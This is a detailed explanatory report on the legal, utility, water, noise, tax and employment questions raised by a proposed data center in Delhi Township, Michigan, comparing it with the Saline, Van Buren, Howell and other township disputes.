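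Advisers to local governments therefore tell them not to attempt a ban. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that it is a common misconception that townships can ban data centers. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan gave WKAR (2026) a similar warning. A handout from the association recommends regulating data centers instead. Townships may choose the districts where data centers can go, require special use permits, and set standards for noise, infrastructure and distance from property lines. They may not arbitrarily block an application that complies.

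Very strict rules could amount to a ban, although the association said it had not yet seen this in Michigan. A developer, Wixom Industrial One, has since alleged that Wixom, a city northwest of Detroit, used the company's rough plan for a three-building campus to write rules that would exclude any data center (Rajkovic, 2026, *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*).

Delhi Township's safest legal course is to allow data centers somewhere, under conditions that a serious developer could meet. That may be hard to explain to residents who heard the supervisor promise there would be none. In neighboring Mason, council member Elaine Ferris faced a recall election in November over a data center vote, according to *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026). Ferris said the vote was meant to protect the city, and she had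 wanted rules in place before a developer arrived.

### Why moratoriums are uncertain in court

A moratorium gives a township time to write such rules, but its legal basis is thin. No Michigan statute authorizes local moratoriums or sets a procedure for them, according to *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*, from MSU Extension, Michigan State University's public education service. The Zoning Enabling Act allows interim zoning for up to a year, renewable for up to two more, but only while a community prepares its first zoning ordinance, and Delhi Township already has one.

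Local governments base moratoriums on their general power to protect public health, safety and welfare. MSU Extension's *Caution* describes this authority as only "inferred" and suggests writing a moratorium provision into the zoning ordinance. It advises officials to put the facts that justify a moratorium on the public record and to limit it to six months, with perhaps one extension of the same length.

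Courts ask whether a moratorium's length is reasonable for the work involved. MSU Extension cites a case in which a court upheld a 182-day moratorium. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who helps municipalities write data center rules, told Michigan Public that pauses of six months to a year are generally defensible. *What is a Data Center?*, a guide from SEMCOG, southeast Michigan's regional planning body, repeats MSU Extension's warning that courts will probably be skeptical of anything longer than a year.

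If Delhi Township's trustees extend their 12-month pause, showing steady work on the rules will put them in a much better position. Such work is slow. According to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* page, the city council asked for a review of its zoning rules on November 18, 2025, and the public hearing on a draft took place on June 29, 2026, more than seven months later.

How a township adopts a moratorium may matter more than how long it lasts. A board can pass a resolution in one evening, but an amendment to the zoning ordinance requires notice and a planning commission hearing. In *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al* (2018), a wind energy developer argued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that a township had violated the Zoning Enabling Act by adopting a moratorium by resolution. The judge ruled for the developer on that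 claim, but a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind Michigan courts.

In 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals declined to settle the question in a dispute over another wind project, in Speaker Township. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), the trial judge found that the township should have amended its zoning ordinance and that its moratorium served no legitimate governmental purpose, and ordered it to consider the developer's application. The township denied the application and then adopted a new moratorium by the procedure the developer had said was necessary. The Court of Appeals dismissed the township's appeal because a ruling would no longer have affected the dispute.

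A cautious municipality treats a moratorium as a zoning amendment from the start. Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) is an article of its zoning ordinance and begins with the township's reasons, including the public's concerns about health and safety. Wixom instead used a resolution. It is unclear which method Delhi Township used in April. If it used a resolution, a developer could challenge the moratorium on that ground, even if its length was reasonable.

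Lawyers describe these risks differently depending on their clients. Foster Swift, a firm that advises municipalities, calls a moratorium "a legitimate and well-established tool." According to an article for developers in the National Law Review, a moratorium is "not necessarily a dead end," and Michigan law limits how local governments may adopt or extend one. Both can be correct, since a moratorium that is lawful in principle may still fail because of how officials adopted it.

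Two lawsuits filed in August 2026 could bring clearer answers. Wixom Industrial One sued the city of Wixom on August 7 over its six-month moratorium. Ten days later, the developer Raeden and the landowner Cal Realty sued Gibraltar, a city south of Detroit, over a one-year moratorium. Planet Detroit reported that Raeden had submitted its site plan for a 100 MW data center before Gibraltar adopted the moratorium, and that the zoning already permitted data centers on the property. Brian Connolly, a real estate researcher at the University of Michigan, said moratoriums on new land uses tend to survive in court unless officials extend them indefinitely. He suspected that Raeden had sued to get the city to negotiate.

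Lighthouse would have had a weaker case than either developer. Delhi Township adopted its moratorium six months before the announcement, and the site needed a rezoning anyway, so Lighthouse could not have claimed that the township changed the rules while the company waited for a decision.

Courts elsewhere apply different state laws, so their decisions are of limited use in Michigan. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reports that a federal court largely dismissed a developer's lawsuit over a moratorium in Nashville in October 2026. Hill County, Texas, responded to a lawsuit by repealing its moratorium and adopting a new approval procedure before any court ruled, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The cost of a lawsuit can lead a local government to end a moratorium, whether or not the moratorium is legal.

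### Saline Township's refusal and settlement

Saline Township is the Michigan case that worries local officials most, and the Michigan Townships Association calls it a "cautionary tale." On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4-1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for Related Digital's data center. Township treasurer Jennifer Zink said the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it (Planet Detroit, 2025). Two days after the vote, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued.

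The plaintiffs' main claim was exclusionary zoning. The Sun Times News reported their argument that the township had no data centers and no land zoned for industry or research, and that the map of future uses in its master plan showed no such land. The zoning ordinance included an industrial and research category, but no property was in it. The plaintiffs argued that a category with no land is invalid, citing a concurring opinion in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Smokler v. Whitfield*. A concurring opinion gives one judge's own reasons and does not bind other courts, so this was not their strongest point.

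The plaintiffs had better support in *Kropf v. Sterling Heights*, a 1974 decision they quoted for the principle that excluding a legitimate land use entirely carries "a strong taint of unlawful discrimination." They also claimed that the refusal was arbitrary and violated their right to due process, and they objected to the existing zoning, which allowed only farms and large residential lots.

The board settled within weeks. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that the board met with lawyers in closed session for more than two hours, after which every member except the supervisor, Jim Marion, supported an agreement. Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* reports that the board voted 4-1 on October 1 to negotiate a settlement. Judge Julia Owdziej signed the resulting consent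 judgment, which was filed on October 15.

Fred Lucas, Saline Township's attorney, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils." He attributed the township's weak position largely to its lack of industrial areas. Opposing counsel had also warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages. Lucas told residents that a township in northern Michigan had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, an outcome he called rare but possible. The same amount would have come to about $22,000 for each of Saline Township's 2,277 residents.

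The settlement also gave the township concessions it could not have won by defending the lawsuit. Related Digital agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects. It accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, agreed not to expand the data center or use water for cooling, and promised a fund for dismantling the facility. About 200 acres of the property would remain farmland, wetlands and open space. Lucas thought that finally having an industrial site would help protect the township from further exclusionary zoning claims.

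Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have demanded far more or gone to court. The payments total $14 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the project's later price of $16 billion. But the board was negotiating under the threat of a judgment that could have ruined the township, and if the township had lost in court, it could have ended up with the data center and none of the payments.

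No judge ruled on the exclusionary zoning claim, so the settlement did not establish that the refusal was illegal. Landry, the lawyer who would have had to argue against the claim, had told residents that the plaintiffs had evidence for it. Lucas thought other communities might have more room to resist.

### Challenges after the settlement

In January 2026, the board updated the zoning map to match the consent judgment. The Zoning Enabling Act allows a township to do this without going through the planning commission. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reported that the vote prevented residents from putting the data center on the ballot. Related Digital called accusations of an improper rezoning "100% false" and said the board had only made the map match the judgment.

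Kathryn Haushalter, who owned land nearby, asked the court to let her join the case so she could try to overturn the settlement. Her lawyer argued that the board had violated Michigan's Open Meetings Act by never voting in public on the final agreement. He relied on minutes that recorded a vote in closed session. The township said the minutes were wrong, according to The Sun Times News (2026). He also argued that the agreement amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance barred. The judge denied Haushalter's request, Planet Detroit reported.

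Haushalter and other residents had filed a separate complaint on January 28, seeking a court order to make officials carry out a legal duty. It is unclear how that case ended. Construction had begun by August. That month, another resident asked the State Tax Commission to intervene over the project's property tax break, alleging that the township had skipped required steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

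### How Delhi Township's position differed

| | Saline Township, 2025 | Delhi Township, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request before the board | Rezoning of 575 acres | None |
| Board's action | 4-1 refusal | 6-0 resolution of opposition |
| Reasons the board or its members gave | Master plan, fire and emergency services | "Overwhelming" opposition |
| Industrial land | None zoned for industry, according to the plaintiffs | Industrial sites beside the property |
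| Landowners | Joined the lawsuit | Position unclear |
| Population | 2,277 | 27,710 |
| Developer's response | Lawsuit after two days | Withdrawal after ten days |

The most important difference from the Saline Township case is that Delhi Township had not denied any application. On October 31, Lighthouse therefore could not have filed a lawsuit like the one in Saline Township. It would first have had to challenge the moratorium or wait for it to end, then apply, go through the hearings and be denied.

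In such a case, Delhi Township could have offered to allow data centers in an existing industrial area, an option Saline Township did not have. But if Delhi's ordinance allowed data centers in none of its industrial areas, that land would have helped the developer by showing that the township had suitable places for one.

The Delhi board would have needed better reasons for a formal refusal than the one in its resolution. Landry warned Saline Township's residents that a judge would rely on facts and evidence. Noise measurements at nearby homes or a study of the power supply would be much more relevant to whether a site is suitable than a count of hostile emails. The trustees had time to gather such evidence because nobody had applied.

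Delhi Township could also have borne the cost of a lawsuit more easily than Saline Township. A $50 million judgment would have come to about $1,800 per Delhi resident, a heavy burden but a small fraction of what Saline Township's residents faced. A larger township can therefore take more legal risk before settling.

### The state proposals of 2026

Governor Whitmer and Democrats in the legislature proposed new rules for data centers in the summer of 2026. The proposals mainly concerned costs, resources and secrecy, and would have left most of the law on local refusals unchanged.

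House Democrats introduced House Bills 6135 to 6142 in June. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan House Democrats pitch transparency, community benefit requirements for data centers* (2026), the bills would require data centers to pay the full cost of supplying their electricity and would limit their water use. Developers would have to sign community benefits agreements, which are contracts that set out what the host community receives. Projects would also need labor agreements and a fund to restore the site if the project failed. Other measures in the package would require a study of data center noise and ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and local officials during discussions of tax incentives. Senate Democrats had announced a similar package a week earlier, without the noise measure.

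The community benefits requirement would affect local power most directly, by letting a township negotiate and enforce an offer like Lighthouse's community fund. It is unclear whether the bill would allow a project to proceed without a signed agreement. If it would not, a township could block a project by refusing to sign. If the developer only had to negotiate in good faith, the township would gain leverage but no veto.

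The NDA ban would have changed nothing in Delhi Township, where officials said they had signed no NDAs. The noise study could help any township that needed evidence to support its noise limits. None of the measures that Michigan Advance described would change section 207, so a township still could not exclude data centers altogether if a developer demonstrated a need for them.

Whitmer announced her own plan on July 15. It aimed to make data centers pay the full cost of their construction and operations without raising costs for residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026). Jackson (2026) reported in *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* that the plan combined new laws with a pledge for companies to sign. A pledge could influence companies that care about their reputation in Michigan, but it would not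 give a township new grounds for refusing a rezoning.

A statewide moratorium would affect local decisions more. Senate Bills 1018 to 1020, introduced by Republican Senator Jim Runestad, would have paused data center development until April 1, 2027. Members of both parties had introduced a similar package in the House in February. A state law would remove doubt about townships' authority to impose a pause, because the legislature writes the zoning law. The Senate bills would have had little practical effect in Delhi Township, since its own moratorium was also due to expire in April 2027. Governor Whitmer said she would not sign a statewide moratorium.

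It is unclear whether either chamber has voted on any of these bills. Bills that have not passed when the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. Whitmer's opposition to a moratorium will matter less after that, because she is leaving office. Blitchok (2026) reported in *Data center news* on November 30 that advocacy groups expect a statewide moratorium from the incoming Benson administration.

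## What would the data center have meant for electricity, water, taxes and jobs?

LEAP and Lighthouse gave only a few figures for Delhi Township: a power demand of 700 MW to 1 GW, a community fund of at least $20 million and an estimated $50 million in taxes. The project had no design or end user, so its other effects can only be estimated from general studies and similar projects, mainly those in Saline and Van Buren townships.

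At the proposed size, the data center would have used as much electricity as roughly 600,000 to 900,000 Michigan homes and would probably have employed no more than a few hundred people permanently. Its effects on electricity bills, water and noise would have depended mostly on contracts and design choices that nobody had made yet.

*Data Centers in Michigan* (2026), by the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, is the most detailed study of these questions in the state. It finds that the economic benefits of data centers are modest and that critics often overstate the harms. The Council's board includes executives of Consumers Energy and DTE Energy, Michigan's two largest utilities, which earn money by selling power to data centers, so there is reason for some caution about the study's reassuring findings on electricity. Its doubts about jobs and growth are more persuasive because they don't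 help the utilities' case.

### How much electricity the site would have used

A data center's size in megawatts is the most power it is meant to draw at one time. Its consumption over a year also depends on how hard the computers work. If the Delhi Township site had drawn 80 percent of its capacity on average, its annual use would have been:

- 700 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = about 4.9 million megawatt-hours, or 4.9 terawatt-hours (TWh)
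- 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = about 7.0 TWh

The 80 percent is an assumption, and a campus that opened in phases would have used much less in its first years.

A typical Michigan household uses about 8 megawatt-hours a year, so 4.9 TWh would supply about 610,000 households and 7.0 TWh about 880,000, or 15 to 22 percent of the state's roughly 4 million households. Wayne Forward equates 100 MW with about 83,000 homes, which gives similar totals of 581,000 homes for 700 MW and 830,000 for 1 GW. Wayne Forward appears to assume that a data center runs at full power all year and that each home uses more electricity than is typical in Michigan, and these two differences nearly cancel out.

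Auto plants are more familiar large electricity customers in Michigan. Wayne Forward puts an assembly plant's demand at 9 to 22 MW, so matching a 700 MW data center would take more than 30 plants, even at the top of that range. Many factories also use less power at night or on weekends, while a data center's demand is nearly constant.

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan thinks people who already have frequent power cuts have little reason to fear that a hyperscale data center would make them worse. These data centers usually connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, while most household outages begin on the local lines that bring power to homes. A shortage of power plants could still affect everyone if demand grew faster than supply. The Council thinks regulators would prevent that, but that doing so could raise rates.

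### Which utility would have served it

It is unclear which utility would have supplied the site. The most likely candidates were Consumers Energy, which serves much of the Lower Peninsula, and the Lansing Board of Water & Light, a city-owned utility that also serves suburban customers. DTE, the supplier for the Saline and Van Buren projects, serves southeast Michigan.

The choice of utility would have determined who protected other customers. The Michigan Public Service Commission, whose three members the governor appoints, regulates the rates of Consumers Energy and DTE. It does not set the rates of city-owned utilities, so the Lansing utility would have needed safeguards of its own.

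A 700 MW customer would also have been a much bigger addition for a city utility than for Consumers Energy. In the fall of 2025, Consumers said it was close to agreements with three data centers that would need a combined 2 GW, Bridge Michigan reported.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

WKAR (2025) reported that residents around Lansing had worried about their electricity bills since at least the Deep Green proposal. Lighthouse listed "energy affordability" among its aims, but it is unclear how it planned to protect other customers. Utilities and developers elsewhere in Michigan argue that a data center can lower bills, but whether it does depends on who pays for the new equipment.

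Much of a utility's spending goes to power plants, poles and wires, which cost about the same however much electricity customers buy. Suppose a utility has $2 billion a year in these fixed costs and sells 20 TWh a year, so the fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 5 TWh a year and the utility needs no new equipment, they fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose the utility must spend an extra $750 million a year on plants and lines for the data center. If it divides that among all its customers, the share rises to 11 cents, and households pay more than before. If the data center pays the $750 million itself, everyone else still gets the 8-cent rate.

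Customers would be worst off if the utility built the equipment and the data center then closed. Those remaining would have to cover $2.75 billion with 20 TWh of sales, or almost 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a serious risk with artificial intelligence because a utility may pay for a power plant over decades, while demand for computing could change in a few years.

To deal with that risk, Consumers Energy proposed that data center operators sign 15-year contracts guaranteeing consistent electricity use and pay steep exit fees if they reduced operations or left early. The utility's director of cost and pricing told regulators that the aim was to keep investments for data centers from raising everyday customers' rates. The commission's final terms may differ in detail from the proposal. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, the commission has ordered utilities to prove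 that any very large customer will not increase rates for others.

A 15-year contract would still leave some risk with other customers if the equipment took 30 years to pay off. Exit fees help only if the data center's owner can pay them. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, so a utility would want security from the parent company or the end user. That security would have been especially important with Lighthouse, which had no public record of finished data centers.

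Governor Whitmer has cited a law that bans utilities from passing the cost of generating power for data centers on to other customers, Michigan Public reported. Such a ban is difficult to enforce because a new plant or power line usually serves many customers, and regulators must decide how much of it the data center made necessary. *Data Centers in Michigan Report Overview* (2026), from the Michigan Chamber, a business lobby, says existing laws and oversight already help protect ratepayers and water, but it also supports strengthening them.

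The evidence in Michigan is mildly reassuring so far. Newman (2026) interviewed experts for *Fact check* and concluded that data centers were not raising the state's electricity rates, "at least not yet." The qualification matters because the Saline Township site was still under construction. The Citizens Research Council found that elsewhere in the country, other customers had probably paid some of the costs of serving new data centers, but that these costs explained only a fraction of recent rate increases. Material costs, natural disasters and stricter reliability rules had also pushed rates up.

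### The dispute over DTE's contracts

DTE's contracts for the Saline Township data center show why customers may distrust promises that their bills won't rise. The utility agreed to supply 1.4 GW, which would increase its demand by about 25 percent. It planned to use spare capacity and a $2 billion battery installation that the developers would pay for. DTE said existing customers' rates would not go up.

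The utility asked for approval through a fast procedure called *ex parte*. Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) explains that a utility can use it by showing that its plans won't affect consumers' prices, and the case can then proceed without briefs from outside groups. But those groups may want to dispute that very claim about prices. In a contested case, they can request documents and cross-examine witnesses before the commission decides.

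The commission conditionally approved the Saline contracts, and Attorney General Dana Nessel appealed. She objected that DTE had heavily redacted the contracts before making them public, and that the visible parts did not prove the companies' claims about rates, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*. The developers said Oracle would finance the whole battery system and that this would save customers money.

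A company may have good reason to keep competitors from learning what it pays for power, so redactions do not show that a contract is bad for the public. But customers cannot check a promise about their bills if they can't see how much the data center must pay, for how long, or what it owes if it leaves. Regulators who have read the full contract can check that promise, so the public has to rely on their judgment.

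Google chose a more open process in Van Buren Township. It told Nessel that it would seek a contested case for its 20-year contract with DTE, Bridge Michigan reported. She welcomed that and criticized the "rushed, back-room deals" over Saline. DTE planned 2.7 GW of supply, from energy storage, renewable sources and the grid, for a data center that would draw 1 GW. The supply figure is larger partly because solar and wind farms rarely produce their full capacity and batteries store power rather than generate it.

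DTE said Google would pay for all the new infrastructure it needed and would reduce pressure on other customers' bills by $1.7 billion over the life of the contract. Divided equally among DTE's 2.3 million customers, that is about $37 a year each, or $3 a month. The $1.7 billion is DTE's own estimate, and the actual benefit would vary between households and businesses.

Despite the contested case, Nessel warned in September 2026 that ratepayers could still end up paying infrastructure costs (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE wants approval for Google data center power contracts*). The commission was expected to decide as early as September 10, but how it ruled is not established. House reported that the project was still going ahead in October.

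None of this had started in Delhi Township. A power contract usually names the company that will use the electricity, and Lighthouse had no such company.

### How the cooling system determines water use

In an evaporative cooling system, water absorbs heat from the servers and some of the water evaporates, so the operator must keep adding more. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and uses fans or chillers to release the heat to the air. These fans and chillers are loud, and they are the main reason closed-loop systems need more electricity than evaporative ones.

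The difference in water use is very large. Wayne Forward gives about 300,000 gallons a day for an average data center and up to 5 million for a hyperscale one. Michigan projects also vary widely:

| Project | Cooling | Expected water use per day |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, 1.4 GW | Closed loop | Similar to an office building, according to the companies |
| Van Buren Township, 1 GW | One open-loop building, two closed-loop | 2 million to 3.5 million gallons |
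| Augusta Township | Not established | 1 million gallons |
| University of Michigan, Ypsilanti Township | Not established | Up to 500,000 gallons |

The largest project in the table is expected to use the least water. Van Buren Township's *Data Center FAQ* (2026) attributes the cooling plan there to the developer and says the two buildings without an open loop may also use forced air. The single open-loop building probably accounts for most of the site's water use.

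It is unclear whether Lighthouse named a cooling system for Delhi Township. With the same cooling mix as the Van Buren project, a 700 MW site would have needed about 1.4 million to 2.5 million gallons of water a day. Wayne Forward's figures imply that a household uses about 300 gallons a day, so that would be enough for 4,700 to 8,200 households. Delhi Township has about 11,000 households, assuming 2.5 people in each. With a closed loop like the one planned in Saline Township, the site might have used little more water than its employees needed.

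The effect on water supply also depends on the source. The Van Buren project would draw on the Great Lakes Water Authority, which takes water from Lake Huron and the Detroit River and can supply up to 2.4 billion gallons a day. The highest estimate of the project's water use is less than 0.2 percent of that. Communities farther inland often pump groundwater, and a local well system could struggle to meet the same demand. It is unclear which system would have supplied the Delhi Township site or how much spare capacity it had.

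The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, near Ann Arbor, stopped supplying or promising water and sewer service to new data centers for 12 months while it studied its system, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. Brenda Stumbo, a member of its board, said two large data centers could take up its capacity and leave none for new homes or businesses. The utility's wastewater plant had an estimated 4 million to 5 million gallons a day of spare capacity, but this is only a rough guide to how many data centers it could serve, because water that evaporates never reaches the sewer.

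The Citizens Research Council of Michigan considers data centers unlikely to threaten the state's water resources. That conclusion is reasonable for Michigan as a whole, but people in Delhi Township could have learned little from it about the effect on a particular well or pumping station. A township could largely resolve concerns about local water by requiring closed-loop cooling, as long as residents accepted more fans and higher power demand.

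### Noise

Noise deserved more attention than water at the Delhi Township site because of the housing nearby. The Citizens Research Council calls noise the most concerning negative effect of data centers and says towns can protect neighbors from it, but only if permitting officials give it particular attention.

The constant noise comes mainly from cooling equipment. Wayne Forward describes a persistent low-frequency sound that may affect some residents' quality of life. Backup generators are louder, but operators normally run them only during tests and power failures. A Van Buren Township resident told Planet Detroit that diesel generators could add to noise and air pollution. If each generator produced 2.5 MW, a 700 MW campus would need 280 of them for full backup, so even routine tests could take a lot of time.

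A simple decibel limit may not protect residents enough. Officials usually measure noise on the A-weighted scale, which counts low-pitched sound less because human ears are less sensitive to it. But low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a hum that meets the limit outdoors can still disturb someone in bed. The Council argues in its full report that standard noise assessments are insufficient for data centers. It is unclear whether Saline Township's 55-decibel limit treats low frequencies separately.

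In open air, sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from it doubles. If the 423 acres in Delhi Township formed a square, each side would be about 4,300 feet long, so a compact group of buildings in the middle could stand more than 1,000 feet from the nearest property line. A campus spread across the whole site would not have that buffer. Lighthouse had published no layout, so it was unclear how close the fans would be to the nearest bedroom.

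### The sales and use tax exemption

Michigan charges a 6 percent sales tax on most goods and a matching use tax on goods bought elsewhere and used in the state. A law passed in December 2024 exempts large data centers that serve a single company. The exemption covers servers, software, cooling equipment, backup generators and construction materials. It runs through 2050 and could be extended to 2065.

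To qualify, a data center must create at least 30 jobs that pay 150 percent or more of the regional median wage, or about $75,000 a year on average, according to an estimate by the Citizens Research Council of Michigan. It must also get 90 percent of its energy from clean sources. Environmental groups wanted utilities to put clean energy commitments into their contracts with data centers because DTE and Consumers Energy were planning new gas plants. Under Michigan's climate law, gas plants that capture their carbon emissions count as clean.

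The exemption is worth far more for an artificial intelligence data center than its supporters first suggested. Bridge Michigan reported that it was expected to be worth tens of millions of dollars per facility. The Council estimated that the Saline Township data center could hold more than $50 billion worth of chips, on top of nearly $5 billion in land, buildings and other equipment. At 6 percent, the tax on $55 billion would be $3.3 billion. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the Council estimated the tax on replacements at about $600 million a year.

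A 700 MW data center with the same density of chips would hold about $25 billion worth. That is two and a half times Lighthouse's price for the whole project, so the $10 billion probably did not include a full set of such chips. The exemption would have saved the end user about $1.5 billion on that first set. A company that used the site for ordinary cloud storage would have needed cheaper equipment and saved less.

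These sums are a loss to the state only if the data center would have come to Michigan anyway. The head of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, testified in January 2025 that no hyperscale data center had located in a state that taxed its equipment. His members benefit from such exemptions, but the costs make the claim plausible. The Council points to Maine as a partial exception because it attracted a proposal for a 100 to 300 MW site despite having a 5.5 percent tax and no exemption. The Council is confident that Saline's developers would not have chosen Michigan without the tax break, but it says nobody can estimate the total cost of the law.

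A growing number of legislators and advocates support repealing the exemption, according to Bridge Michigan. It is unclear whether either chamber has voted on repeal. The Council suggests a partial exemption or a cap, which would bring in some revenue and might discourage speculative proposals. Repeal would probably have made it much harder for Lighthouse to find an end user in Delhi Township, whatever the township board thought.

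### Local property tax

The township would have benefited mainly through property tax. Local governments set their rates in mills, and one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of taxable value. In Michigan, a new building's taxable value is about half its market price, so a $2 billion building would bring in about $1 million a year for each mill. The county, schools, library and other local bodies also levy mills on the same property.

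Two tax breaks can greatly reduce the amount. A township may grant an industrial facilities abatement, which cuts most property taxes on a new project in half for up to 12 years. The township's decision also reduces what the county and schools collect. Saline Township's settlement said the companies would seek such an abatement, and the Council reports that it lasts through 2039. Delhi Township's board would have had to approve any abatement there, so it could have refused or asked for something in return.

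The other tax break covers equipment. Michigan exempts most machinery used for industrial processing on land zoned for industry, and the Council says data center chips appear to qualify. If so, the owner would have paid little or no local property tax on the most valuable part of the project. Rezoning the Delhi Township land for industrial use could have helped the owner get the exemption as well as permission to build.

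Revenue estimates vary widely. The Council reports that the Saline Township data center should pay the township an average of $1.6 million a year through 2039, more than double the $754,000 the township collected in property taxes in 2025. About $8 million more a year would go to schools, mostly through a statewide fund. Wayne Forward cites a model in which a 1 GW data center pays about $46 million a year: $21.4 million to county government, $5.3 million to local authorities and $19.6 million to schools. The Saline figures are more useful for a township considering an offer because they reflect an actual abatement and leave out the untaxed chips.

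Saline's total of about $10 million a year would be $5 million if scaled down to 700 MW. At that rate, it would take ten years to reach Lighthouse's estimate of $50 million. Under Wayne Forward's model, the total at that size would be about $32 million a year. Lighthouse's estimate was therefore believable as a total over several years, but high as an annual figure.

The township's own share would have been much smaller. At Saline Township's tax rate and with the same abatement, a project half the size would pay about $800,000 a year, or $29 per Delhi Township resident, though Delhi Township's own rate would change that figure. The $20 million community fund, about $720 per resident, would have equaled 25 years of those tax payments. The fund was worth a lot to the township, but only if the developer was legally bound to pay it. The University of Michigan's guidebook advises local governments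 to get commitments in writing and to ask for a property tax guarantee.

The state would have gained little income tax once construction ended. In the Council's example, a data center with 60 workers and a total payroll of $3.6 million would bring in $153,000 a year.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The companies behind the Saline Township project announced 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs at the site and 1,500 jobs across the county. It is unclear how many jobs LEAP or Lighthouse promised in Delhi Township.

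Studies agree that building a data center takes far more people than running one, but differ on how many permanent jobs it creates. Wayne Forward cites an estimate of 0.15 to 0.35 permanent workers per megawatt, which gives 105 to 245 for a 700 MW site and 150 to 350 for a 1 GW site. The Citizens Research Council says employment does not grow in proportion to size, and that even the largest data centers typically have fewer than 100 permanent workers, including contractors such as security guards. The Switch data center near Grand Rapids reported 26 jobs in 2023, with average pay of $58,000, before it expanded from 10 MW to more than 300 MW.

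The Council's estimate is better supported because it draws on earlier sites, where most of the promised jobs did not appear. The 450 jobs promised in Saline would be more than four times the Council's usual maximum. That number could still prove right, since few data centers as large as Saline's have operated for long, but a township should treat it as a promise until the company has hired the people.

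Both estimates are low relative to the investment. Saline's 450 permanent jobs for $16 billion come to about $36 million per job. In 2022, General Motors announced a $7 billion investment in two Michigan factories and promised 4,000 jobs, or $1.75 million per job. For Delhi Township, even the highest estimate for a 700 MW site, 245 jobs, would have meant about $41 million per job.

A factory also supports suppliers and nearby businesses, while a finished data center buys few local goods or services. By some estimates, each data center job creates ten jobs elsewhere, which the Council considers an extreme overestimate. Saline's developers claimed about three jobs in the county for each one at the site. People who design artificial intelligence systems rarely work in the buildings that run them, so a data center would have brought few of those jobs to Holt.

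The construction work would have benefited the area. At Wayne Forward's rate of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, a 700 MW project would have employed about 490 to 1,400 people. A single building usually takes one to two years, and a campus built in phases could provide work for longer. Developers in a hurry may pay skilled workers up to 30 percent more than usual, which can draw electricians away from housing, factories and hospitals. Michigan already has a shortage of workers in some trades. It is unclear how much of the work would have gone to Delhi Township residents, since contractors on large projects hire from across a region.

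Communities can sometimes negotiate for longer-lasting benefits. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paired its data centers with a training program meant to reach more than 1,000 students in five years and a laboratory to help manufacturers use artificial intelligence. Such an agreement needs an end user with money and a reason to stay in the area. Lighthouse could have promised to look for an end user, but could not have made those commitments on the end user's behalf.

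## How does Delhi Township compare with other communities that faced data centers?

Most other data center disputes in Michigan lasted months, and several began with private talks between officials and developers. Their outcomes depended more on whether the project needed a new zoning decision from elected officials than on how open the developer had been.

| Community | How residents learned of the plan | NDAs | Local government's response | Latest known status |
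|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi Township | Backers' press conference | None, according to officials | 6-0 resolution of opposition | Developer withdrew, November 2026 |
| Howell Township | Legal notice and Facebook, five months after talks began | Some officials signed | Moratorium | Developers withdrew, December 2025 |
| Mason | Unclear; a dispute over zoning rules came first | Unclear | Adopted rules, then repealed them | Landowner seeking annexation |
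| Van Buren Township | Site plan review, before Google was named | Used, but unclear who signed | Approval | Opening planned for late 2027 |
| Ypsilanti Township | Unclear | Unclear | Moratorium on large power structures | University going ahead |
| Lowell Township | Applications filed through a proxy firm | Officials reportedly signed | 5-2 vote against a moratorium | Township drafting rules |
| Meridian Township | No proposal | Not applicable | Six-month moratorium | Renewal unclear |

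### Howell Township: private talks and a withdrawal

In Howell Township, the developers did much of what LEAP later promised to avoid. Randee LLC and Stantec Consulting Michigan wanted to build a $1 billion data center on 1,077 acres, most of it farmland. They began meeting township officials in April 2025 under the name "Project Splitrock," and some officials signed NDAs, Planet Detroit reported. On September 8, the township published a newspaper notice of the planning commission's hearing, which was 15 days later. It also wrote to people within 300 feet of the site. Many other residents found out on Facebook, where a local group about the data center grew to more than 1,400 members in eight days.

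Officials seem to have lost public trust over the NDAs and learned little in return. Brent Kilpela, the assessor and deputy supervisor, said the agreements ultimately yielded little information, and he did not know Stantec was involved until the hearing. The developers described their client only as a Fortune 100 company and planned to identify it once the township had approved the project.

A resident of a neighboring township obtained emails about the project through a public records request. In them, Kilpela compared the project to "winning the Power Ball." A landowner on a bus tour of Ohio data centers, which the utility DTE had helped organize, wrote to officials that "you guys are dead" if they postponed the hearing. Kilpela later said he did not believe the deadline.

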